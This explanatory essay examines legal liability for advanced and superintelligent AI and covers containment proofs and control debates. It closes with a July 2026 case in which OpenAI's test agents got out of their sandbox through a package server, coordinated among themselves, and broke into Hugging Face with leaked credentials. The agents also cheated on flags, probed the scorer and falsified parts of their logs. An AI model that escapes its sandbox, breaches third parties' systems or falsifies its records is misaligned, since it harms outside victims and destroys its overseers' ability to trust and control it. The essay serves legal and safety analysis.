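# Whether law can constrain superintelligent AI, and who answers for what it does

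## What it means to control an AI system and to hold someone responsible for it

*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, an essay the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote before the turn of the century, describes a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. As far as anyone knows, no such AI system exists, but people already disagree about whether law could constrain one. Some argue that no rule can bind a system far more capable than the humans who write the rules. Others reply that law doesn't need to bind the system, because it can bind the companies and people who build it, run it and profit from it.

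The evidence so far comes from systems weaker than a superintelligence, mainly AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or computer code. Lawsuits and statutes about agents are good evidence of what the law covers but poor evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

### Three claims that often run together

Controlling an AI system means directing it towards the goals its operators chose, containing it (keeping it from affecting anything outside a set boundary) and stopping it when it goes wrong. Engineers try to do all three today. They run a system in a sandbox, an isolated computer with few channels to the outside, and they keep a way to switch it off, though switching it off is hard when copies run on many machines at once. The uncontrollability claim is that humans could not reliably direct, contain or stop a superintelligence. Its defenders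 can cite a 2021 mathematical proof about containment.

Even if nobody could control a superintelligence, it would not follow that nobody could prevent its construction or that no court could make anyone answer for what it did, though these claims are often made together. If a laboratory breeds a dangerous virus and lets it escape, nobody can direct the virus, and after a few weeks nobody can contain it. But the laboratory needed premises, trained staff and supplies, so a government could have refused it permission to start. After the escape, the victims can sue the laboratory's owners and prosecutors can charge them. Prevention and responsibility depend on what humans can do to other humans, even when they cannot control the finished system.

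Something similar already happens with AI on a small scale. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) describes an experiment on a language model that Meta had spent an estimated $5 million training to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent roughly $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the model then gave step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. The model was open-weight, meaning that Meta had published its trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware could run it. Meta could not recall the altered copy, but it was still clear who had trained the model and who had altered it.

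Whether anyone could prevent a superintelligence depends on money, hardware and politics. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a field dominated by a handful of companies that together spend hundreds of billions of dollars, several of them in close partnership with a small group of cloud providers. A government that wanted to intervene would have few companies to deal with, at least for now. Governments would also have to agree with one another. Arbel and colleagues argue from earlier examples in international law that governments can collaborate effectively on emerging technologies, but a precedent from another technology is weak evidence about a race in which each side fears falling behind.

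The uncontrollability claim bears on responsibility in one way. If a superintelligence killed most people, or took power from their governments, no working court would be left to hear a lawsuit, so liability could not be enforced. That is a strong reason to want rules that take effect before such harm occurs.

### How the law works on people and companies

The law's commands apply to legal persons, meaning humans and entities, such as corporations, that can hold rights and duties, own property, and be sued or prosecuted. Suppose a freight broker rents an AI agent from the company that trained it and tells the agent to find cheaper storage. The agent comes across a warehouse firm's booking system, guesses a password, and overwrites the servers' basic software, so they never start again. The company that trained the agent is the developer, and the broker that put it to work is the deployer.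 The warehouse firm has no relationship with either.

A preventive rule applies before harm occurs. A statute might require a developer to test its agents for hacking before release, or forbid release without a licence, and the developer would have to comply even if its agents never caused harm. Liability is a duty to answer for harm after it occurs, by paying damages or suffering punishment. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) places a third mechanism between the two, which is to penalise a company for breaking a safety rule. A regulator can fine the company, or in egregious cases prosecutors can charge it, possibly before the breach has caused any harm.

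If the warehouse firm sues, it brings a civil case for money, and in most such cases it has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. If the state prosecutes, it brings a criminal case to punish the defendant and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contract, applies to AI without a special statute. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage. According to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, no US statute exempts software in general from tort liability, and Section 230 shields website owners only from liability for what third parties post.

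### Negligence

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. VCU Libraries' textbook *20.3 Negligence Torts* explains the elements using a house painter whose bucket falls. The painter owed the homeowner a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused injury or damage. There would be no case if the bucket had landed on the painter's own car. The warehouse firm would argue that the developer breached its duty by releasing an agent without checking whether it breaks into other people's systems. The firm could make a separate claim against the broker for giving the agent a loose instruction and then not watching it.

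Much of the scholarly argument is about what counts as "foreseeable". *Acting with AI* (2026) objects that a developer cannot predict which error a model will make on a new input, and a user cannot predict which steps an agent will choose. If neither could foresee how the harm would come about, the requirement of a foreseeable cause becomes a fiction that judges apply in hindsight. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues instead that negligence and products liability (the special rules on defective goods) already supply the basic tools, with manufacturers answering for defects and users for careless use. Its examples include self-driving cars and automated medical equipment, but these machines each do a single job, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that can attempt almost anything.

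The objection is weaker than it looks on whether anybody owed a duty. AI companies warn of serious misuse, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect such warnings to help a claimant show that the harm was foreseeable, though they admit that courts handle the concept loosely. *Acting with AI* accepts that foreseeing a general type of harm helps to establish a duty, but raises the harder question of how to divide the fault between developer and user. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) suggests that as a system becomes more autonomous, the user controls less and the division of fault depends more on what the developer could have foreseen. By that reasoning, a company that believes it cannot control its superintelligent system can hardly claim that the harm it does was unforeseeable, and releasing the system may itself be careless.

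Negligence has gaps, however. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that repeatedly enters someone's online database and destroys nothing, though the owner spends heavily on investigating the threat and protecting itself. On his reading, tort law offers that owner no redress, because negligence covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. The warehouse firm, by contrast, can show the court physical damage to its servers. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty of care against releasing agents that do what would be a crime or a deliberate tort if a human did it. US law on the subject is thin. *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, from the American Law Institute, a body that drafts influential statements of US law, records that when the institute announced a project on AI and physical harm in 2024, the scholar leading it said there was not yet enough case law to restate.

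### Liability without fault, and liability for someone else

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the standard examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from someone's dynamite, and argues for treating the most advanced AI in much the same way. The warehouse firm would then have to prove only that the agent wrecked its servers. To decide whether strict liability applies to an activity, US courts weigh the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, and how useful and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think advanced AI could conceivably qualify, but they note that courts rarely add to the list of such activities and usually don't hold a manufacturer strictly liable once a dangerous object has left its control, a limit that would matter most for open-weight models.

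French law gives strict liability a broad scope, English law allows it far less readily, and German law falls between them, according to Max-EuP 2012's *Strict Liability*, an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law. Ramakrishnan opposes extending strict liability to AI models in general because he expects developers to hold back useful capabilities if they have to pay for the harms while much of the benefit goes to others. He thinks negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, partly because most US states have not yet decided whether software counts as a product.

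Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong, as an employer does for an employee. If an engineer at the developer carelessly skipped the safety tests, the developer is liable under the ordinary doctrine. Some scholars want to extend it to the agent, as if it were an employee, but this raises two problems. First, the wrong has to fall within the job. Breaking in to find cheap storage arguably served the broker's purpose, but Ramakrishnan describes an agent that goes out to buy party supplies and defrauds someone in an unrelated exchange. Second, a court would have to decide whether the agent was "negligent", and nobody has a good answer to which human or machine it should be compared with. Comparing it with competent professionals stops working once most of them use the same model.

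### Intent, court orders and the missing defendant

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. If the broker's manager told the agent to break in, the manager committed an ordinary crime, using the agent as a tool. If no human wanted or suspected the break-in, a charge of deliberate hacking will probably fail. Ramakrishnan thinks that an agent pursuing ends can have the kind of intention tort law requires, whether or not it is conscious. Even so, the agent cannot be put on trial, and a prosecutor would have to prove that a person had the guilty state of mind. Legislatures can avoid this problem by creating offences that require only carelessness, or no fault at all.

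An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A judge could order the broker to shut the agent down and the developer to withdraw it, and could fine or jail people who disobeyed. Such an order works only to the extent that the defendant can comply. If the agent had copied itself onto machines that neither company ran, an order to switch it off would achieve little, but an order to stop training its successor would still be effective.

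A corporation has no body or mind either, yet the warehouse firm can sue one. Statutes make a corporation a legal person when it is registered, and the law then treats the acts and knowledge of certain employees and directors as the company's own. It has an address for legal papers and may have assets that a court can seize. Even a dormant shell company has this legal status, which does not depend on intelligence. Courts treat an AI system, however intelligent, as an object that people make and use. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) discusses the result as a "responsibility gap", in which a system can cause harm but cannot be responsible for it. A legislature could change an AI system's status, and Argentina's plan for companies without people has made that question more immediate. For now, the gap is narrower than its name suggests, because several people are usually involved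 in making or using the system.

### Whom a rule can reach

| Party | Part in the example | What a rule can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the agent | Tests, safeguards and reports before release; damages afterwards |
| Deployer | The broker, which put the agent to work | Limits on the agent's access, human oversight; damages |
| User | The employee who typed the instruction | Lawful and careful use; punishment for deliberate misuse |
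| Director | Approved the release | Personal duties to check; personal damages or prosecution |
| Investor | Paid for the training | Conditions on funding |
| Supplier of chips or computing power | Sold the hardware or rents out the servers | Checks on customers; refusal to supply |

The last three are harder to reach with liability. Investors ordinarily lose no more than they put in. Directors are liable for their own wrongs, and Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making them pay personally after a catastrophe if the company had hired no independent evaluators. He also sees a compelling case for holding a cloud provider liable if it keeps supplying computing power in reckless disregard of strong evidence that a model is doing harm, though he might exempt suppliers that were merely careless. Suppliers are easier to reach with a preventive rule, since it can specify in advance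 whom they may serve.

Whether the law acts before or after harm matters most when the harm is very large. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court would award, and damages beyond what it can pay no longer deter it. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer facing ruin may gamble on something riskier to save itself, and that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers that only they are in a position to find. In 2024 he argued that heavy regulation might be premature and that the United States should build on tort law instead. By 2026, with dangerous capabilities emerging, he wanted independent parties to have legal power to check developers before harm occurs.

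Three questions apply to every rule: whom does it cover, does it take effect before or after harm, and does it still work if nobody can control the system? A claim for damages still works after control is lost, as long as a court is operating and the defendant can pay, but an order to switch the system off does not. A ban on building the system requires controlling only the people who would build it.

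## The 2021 proof that a superintelligence cannot be contained

The best-known support for the uncontrollability claim is a mathematical proof. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that total containment is impossible in principle, because there are limits to what any computer can calculate. They posted a first version in 2016, but the work's age matters little because its central theorem is about computer programs in general and rests on a result from the 1930s.

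Press releases from co-authors' institutions made the result sound broader than it is. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* and IMDEA Networks' *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* both said that people could not control a superintelligent AI. The theorem shows only that no single program can check every other program for harm without ever making a mistake.

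### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers prints the sum and halts, while a program whose only instruction is to go back to the start never halts. It is often hard to tell which a given program will do. For example, a program might check the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. It will halt only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742.

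The halting problem is to find a single procedure that can determine, in finite time, whether any given program will halt on any given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in the 1930s that no such procedure exists. Suppose one did, and call it the predictor. A programmer could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, halting if the prediction is "runs forever" and running forever if the prediction is "halts". The predictor is wrong about this program either way, which contradicts the assumption that it works for every program.

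Anyone can still see that the adding program halts. Turing's result means only that no single method gets every program right.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligent machine as a program, R, which takes in data about the state of the world, D, and acts on the world according to what it computes. Containing it takes two functions. Harm(R, D) works out whether running R on D would harm humans. Control(R, D) blocks the run if the answer is yes and allows it if the answer is no. Control depends on Harm, so it is enough to show that a perfect version of Harm cannot exist. The proof turns the halting problem into a question about harm:

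1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so running it hurts nobody.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, once T has finished, performs an action that harms humans.
3. If T halts, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful action. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches it. So HaltHarm harms humans if and only if T halts.
4. Run the perfect harm-checker on HaltHarm. A verdict of "harmful" means that T halts, and "harmless" means that T runs forever.
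5. T and I could be anything, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so no perfect harm-checker exists.

If T were the Goldbach program, for instance, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture before it could give a verdict on HaltHarm.

Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no algorithm can correctly judge, for every possible program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. To apply this result to superintelligence, they explicitly assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the world, and that it has at least one harmful action available. Under these assumptions, checking a superintelligence is as hard as checking all programs, so no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

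The 2021 paper also applies a more general theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Rice showed that if some programs have a property concerning what they do and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Superintelligence is such a property, so no universal test could reveal that a superintelligence had arrived. A statute aimed at superintelligence would need a cruder measure of which systems it covers, such as the computing power used to train them.

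### What the theorem leaves open

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied the following month in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They accept the mathematics but point out that engineers don't need to check arbitrary programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers routinely predict what specific software will do. Specialists in formal verification, who prove mathematically that code meets its specification, have even done this for an operating system.

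CSER also rejects the further assumption, because a designer could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs, and the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They grant that formal verification works for restricted classes of program, such as train-scheduling software, but they don't think a superintelligence could belong to such a class, because its programmers would use a general-purpose language and its input would be the whole world. The language is a weak reason, since programmers write almost all software in general-purpose languages, including software they later verify. The open-ended input is a better reason, since a train network has a limited number of tracks and signals, whereas an agent on the internet may meet almost anything. CSER concedes that complex programs may stay unpredictable in practice.

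The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A finite machine can in principle be checked by going through all its possible states, but for a machine with just one gigabyte of memory, the number of states is more than two billion digits long. The main obstacle to checking real systems is therefore the number of states rather than undecidability.

The theorem shows that a checker must sometimes fail, but the most important point for the law is that it can fail by refusing harmless programs rather than by passing harmful ones. An inspector who opened HaltHarm and found the harmful routine could reject it at once, without working out whether the routine would ever run. A checker that refuses everything it cannot certify never passes a harmful program, as long as its certificates are sound. But if it always gives an answer, it must refuse infinitely many harmless programs.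 If it refused only a finite number, its makers could list them as exceptions and have a perfect checker, which the theorem rules out.

Alfonseca and colleagues also allow for imperfect checkers, whose error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful would at best be "arbitrarily small, yet positive". They add that billions of programs already run on connected devices without any formal guarantee, and that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events ending in a missile launch. People use their phones despite this, but they doubt that such practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. They may be right, but their doubt comes from what they expect a superintelligence to be like, not from the theorem.

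### What caution costs

Even if a cautious checker is possible, having to satisfy it may limit what a system can do. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, suggest designing systems to satisfy the checker from the start. They agree that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system meets a given standard of behaviour, but say engineers can start with components they have proved to meet the standard and combine them only in ways that preserve it. The paper supports an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who see provably safe systems as the only path to general AI that people can control.

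A neural network that does a fixed amount of calculation for each input always halts, so someone could in theory test it on every possible input. This is infeasible in practice because even forty characters of plain text take up 320 bits, which can form more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. A second program, the judge, inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless dummy. The filtered system meets the judge's standard by construction, but it is slower and less accurate.

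Melo, Máximo and colleagues admit that the hard part is writing the judge. When the freight broker's agent guessed a password and wrecked a warehouse firm's servers, a judge would have needed to know whether the agent had permission to log in. That may depend on a contract or a phone call that no computer has a record of. The agent also works in a loop, choosing each step after looking at the result of the last. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), the preprint of their paper, warns that such a loop can destroy the guarantee even when each step halts, because the judge's standard applied to one output at a time. They propose forcing the agent to stop after a set number of steps, which limits how long a task it can take on. Even then, they say, people can only check the system, and it may still fail the check.

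Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects to this approach in a June preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that exhaustive search can settle the safety of one fixed, finite system, but points out that chess is also finite, with roughly 10^44 positions, and no computer could search them all. For systems that rewrite themselves, he applies Rice's theorem to the changes instead of the programs and proves that no general algorithm can tell in advance whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change.

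From this he concludes that only narrow systems, which have stopped changing in any way that matters, can have a lasting certificate of safety. That goes further than the theorem, which rules out only a single algorithm that works for all systems with unrestricted powers to rewrite themselves. He notes that a system limited to a fixed set of permitted changes may escape the result, though it would lose some ability to improve. A developer could also prove that one particular change is safe without contradicting the theorem.

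Gumbau Mezquita is more useful on how each precaution limits the agent. If a monitor works in a restricted language, the agent cannot make any decision that the language cannot express. If the agent must prove that an action is safe before taking it, it has to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too long. An agent that stops for a new inspection after every change cannot operate while it waits, and one that plans only a few steps ahead cannot take long-term consequences into account. A completely isolated agent can do very little. Having another AI system supervise the agent avoids these limits, but then somebody has to certify the supervisor.

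Requiring a proof before each booking would put the broker at a commercial disadvantage. Its agent could deal only with the few warehouses whose systems the agent's developer had modelled in detail, so a rival with an unproven agent would find cheaper storage. A developer that accepts these limits voluntarily may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the limits are worth having, that is a reason to impose them on everyone by law.

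Some researchers accept the impossibility and look for other ways to make AI safe. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* uses the work of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably. CSER's reply applies here too. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation, but what people do with that ability is not random and is often predictable.

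### Arguments about what a superintelligence would do

The 2021 theorem applies to accounting software as much as to a superintelligence, so it cannot explain why a superintelligence would be especially hard to control. The debate relies mostly on informal arguments, which start from the difference in ability between a superintelligence and humans.

Alfonseca and colleagues summarise Bostrom's version, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom treats control as a principal–agent problem, like an owner's difficulty in getting a manager to act in the owner's interest. Humans can limit what the system can do by isolating it, keeping it on poor hardware, making it depend on rewards or installing tripwires that shut it down. They can also try to shape its goals, for example by programming it with ethical principles. Bostrom expects both approaches to backfire. A system told to maximise happiness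 might destroy life on Earth and run fast simulations of happy thoughts instead. One that works for rewards might not trust humans to provide them. Isolation is safer, but a completely isolated system is useless, and Bostrom argues that even a narrow channel of communication leaves some risk.

These are thought experiments, and they depend on a system that pursues its goal single-mindedly and is clever enough to find outcomes its designers missed. But they show a real weakness in ordinary methods of control. An employer can rely on wages and the threat of dismissal because employees need the job, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence would need anything that humans could withhold.

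The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is more pessimistic. In 2012 he proposed letting a confined system answer only yes-or-no questions, and he thought that an AI "should never be let out of the confinement 'box' regardless of circumstances". In *On Controllability of AI* (2020) he argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. People do not fully control aircraft or nuclear reactors either, yet the law permits both at some level of risk. Yampolskiy's position is strongest if a single failure could be irreversible, because even a small chance of failure adds up over years of operation and nobody could learn from the accident.

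Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, made the most detailed recent case that humans could not control a superintelligence in *Control Inversion* (2025). He defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that control is adversarial, and that humans would lose to a system that is faster and better at strategy, whatever constraints were in place at the start.

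That last step needs more argument, because ability does not make up for every shortage of resources. A chess grandmaster with only a king will lose to a beginner who has a king, a queen and a rook. A superintelligence that started with no money, no network connection and no hardware of its own might be in the same position. Aguirre would presumably reply that it would not stay there, because people would build it to do useful tasks, and each task would give it more resources.

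He also argues that control would fail even if the system shared its operators' aims perfectly. Speed is one reason to take this seriously. Aguirre's earlier essay *Keep the Future Human* suggests that superintelligent systems could work hundreds of times faster than people. At two hundred times human speed, a system would do most of a year's work in one of its supervisor's working days, so the supervisor could approve a summary of its decisions but could not review the decisions themselves.

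According to *Import AI 435*, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (Clark, 2025), Aguirre therefore expects AI to act less and less like a tool that gives its users power, and to absorb more and more power itself. People could survive this and still end up in charge of nothing, even if the system never rebelled. A company might let it set prices, then negotiate contracts, then choose suppliers, until no employee knew how to run the business without it. But losing control this way involves a series of decisions by managers and directors, whom the law already has ways to hold responsible.

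### Limits outside the system

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reject the idea that humans are in a contest with a superior mind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people adapted. Much of their case depends on an argument quoted by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025). They divide "intelligence" into capability and power, and argue that a system can gain a great deal of capability without gaining power. For example, a highly capable agent still cannot move the broker's money if the bank requires a human signature.

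Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, they say, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They conclude that people can control an AI system without first giving it the right goals, and they think this is not particularly hard and requires no scientific breakthrough. They consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They also thought that researchers were nowhere near AI that improves itself repeatedly. A year of rapid progress may have made that judgement out of date, but their main argument does not rely on it. Narayanan told O'Reilly that safety does not require extraordinary steps such as pausing AI or banning open models.

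The obvious objection is that slow effects now don't guarantee slow effects later. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic who writes as oliviahelens accepts that AI's impact may be gradual at first but says it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Also, a developer that tests an agent on a machine with a working internet connection exposes outsiders to it before any customer has used it, which is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise when somebody deploys AI, not during development.

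Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Aguirre that it matters who can sign for the bank account, access the network and approve decisions. They expect institutions to keep these powers, while Aguirre expects competition to make institutions give them up. Studying computer programs cannot settle who is right, because that depends on what companies and governments choose to do and what the law requires of them.

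### What follows for a rule addressed to the builder

The 2021 theorem does not mention developers or limit what a legislature can order them to do. A government can refuse a company permission to train a model even if no algorithm can judge all possible programs. In an article by Yuan (2021), Alfonseca compares controlling a human-level AI with controlling a human being "in all circumstances". No legal system has ever had that much control over people, and none relies on it. Legislatures set duties, and officials monitor for breaches and punish them, accepting that enforcement will sometimes fail.

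The theorem affects what a sensible rule can require. No regulator could comply with a statute that required it to approve every harmless system and reject every harmful one. The statute could instead withhold approval until the developer has shown that its system meets a standard. Like the cautious checker, this rule would keep some harmless and useful systems off the market. Legislators would have to decide how much of that loss to accept, or else what rate of error to tolerate. If a system can change itself after approval, the rule would also have to specify when the developer must stop it and have it inspected again.

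Preventive rules of this kind need more exact definitions than liability does. Negligence law can leave "reasonable care" vague because a court applies it after the event. Melo's judge has to decide before each action, and an engineer certifying a model has to decide before its release. The more a rule relies on mathematical proof, the more it depends on how people define harm, and theorems don't help them write that definition.

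If Bostrom, Yampolskiy and Aguirre are right, the duties that matter are those that apply before training or release, and some people go further and call for outright prohibition. Rules for deployers matter more if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because deployers decide what an agent is allowed to access. According to a review of their essay in the law journal Jotwell, they mean that society can control AI through its normal procedures.

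A government could require approval of the most powerful systems without deciding whether a runaway superintelligence is imminent. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses that idea as a science fiction trope, but still favours developing independent expertise to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems.

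## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face under existing law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI built and ran the agents, and has admitted that they were its own. A court would still have to decide whether a company is legally responsible for a break-in that, as far as anyone knows, no human at the company wanted or noticed.

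### What the agents did

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string known as a flag. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox without direct internet access, though the agents could fetch software packages through an internal server. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. It had also left out the classifiers, separate programs that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most the models could do. In a later technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model it had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it does sell, played a smaller part.

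On 8 July, agents reached the public internet through the package server. They also used the server as a message board, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the web and, between 11 and 13 July, used them together with flaws in the platform's software. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, collected more credentials, and copied four private code repositories and some private data.

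OpenAI first said that the agents were seeking the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues, who work for the AI testing organisation METR and for Redwood Research, found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Most had already obtained the flag by cheating, but expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained that way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

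Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering in public models. The company also informed law enforcement. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces part of Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the company. OpenAI went public on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

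Much of this account depends on what OpenAI chose to release. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices, but OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact their findings. They did not check OpenAI's technical report. The agents had also falsified small parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. A plaintiff would want the original logs, and a court could order OpenAI to hand them over.

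### Vicarious liability

In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil starts by comparing the intrusion to one by a human employee. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable as the employer, however carefully it had hired, trained and instructed that person. Hugging Face would have to prove that the employee acted wrongfully, but not that OpenAI was at fault.

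The comparison fails because an agent is neither an employee nor a legal person. Its lack of legal personhood matters more, because something that owes no duties in tort cannot commit a tort for which the company could be vicariously liable. A legislature would therefore have to provide that an agent's conduct can count as a tort, as well as declare agents to be employees.

Weil thinks OpenAI would probably be liable if the law made companies answer for their AI agents as employers answer for their employees. He gives the example of a nightclub, which must answer for a bouncer who handles a customer too roughly at the door but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. He thinks the agents were like the first bouncer, because they were pursuing the high score that OpenAI had set as their goal.

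Whether the agents were doing OpenAI's work is open to dispute. OpenAI ran the test to find out how well its models could hack, and cheating spoiled the measurement. An employee who cheats in a company exam is not obviously doing the company's work. Some agents had also stopped pursuing their own tasks and were gathering access and information for the group. The freight broker's agent is more like an employee doing the company's work, because the broker did want cheap storage.

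### Intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises it as forbidding anyone from obtaining information by "intentionally accessing" a protected computer without authorisation. The agents had no authorisation and obtained information, so a case would depend on intent.

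One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". If a human hacker had written that, it would be strong evidence for the prosecution. But Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, doubts that courts are ready to find the necessary state of mind in anything that is not human (The Straits Times, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). It is also hard to treat the agent's intention as the company's. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, said it would be a stretch to claim that any of these companies meant to hack anyone (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

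Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, does not expect a criminal case to succeed either. He says the company would have to be at least reckless, by which he means substantially certain that the crime would occur and willing to go ahead anyway. Criminal lawyers usually call that degree of certainty knowledge. Recklessness ordinarily means consciously running an unjustified risk, which is easier to prove. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against reckless testing. The CFAA would be an awkward choice because it punishes people who recklessly cause damage only if they gained access intentionally.

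Prosecutors may not want to bring a case. FBI Director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should pursue people who create such models intending to commit a crime. By 24 September the FBI had not announced any investigation.

Hugging Face could bring a civil claim under the same Act without waiting for prosecutors. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, a company suing under the Act must show intentional access, information obtained and a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The loss should be easy to prove, because the Act counts the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring the systems, but Hugging Face would still have to prove intent, as prosecutors would.

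### Why Amazon v. Perplexity is a different case

A federal appeals court has ruled on AI agents under the CFAA, but it decided the case on access rather than intent. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had already told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of Amazon's store. A judge temporarily barred the assistant in March 2026, finding "strong evidence" of a violation, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

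The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August, although The Indian Express gives the date as 5 August. According to the National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the court asked who had entered Amazon's computers and concluded that the user had, with Perplexity's help. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that Amazon's claim under California's computer-access statute was unlikely to succeed either.

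The ruling gives AI companies no general immunity. It concerns a temporary order and the evidence then before the court. Amazon can still argue its case in the lower court. The appeals court left the decision in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

OpenAI could not easily use the same defence, because no customer had sent its agents to Hugging Face. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and picked their own target. The judges stressed that Perplexity's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). If a court looks at whose machines entered the system, it would have reason to hold OpenAI responsible, though the agents sent some of their traffic through other companies' services.

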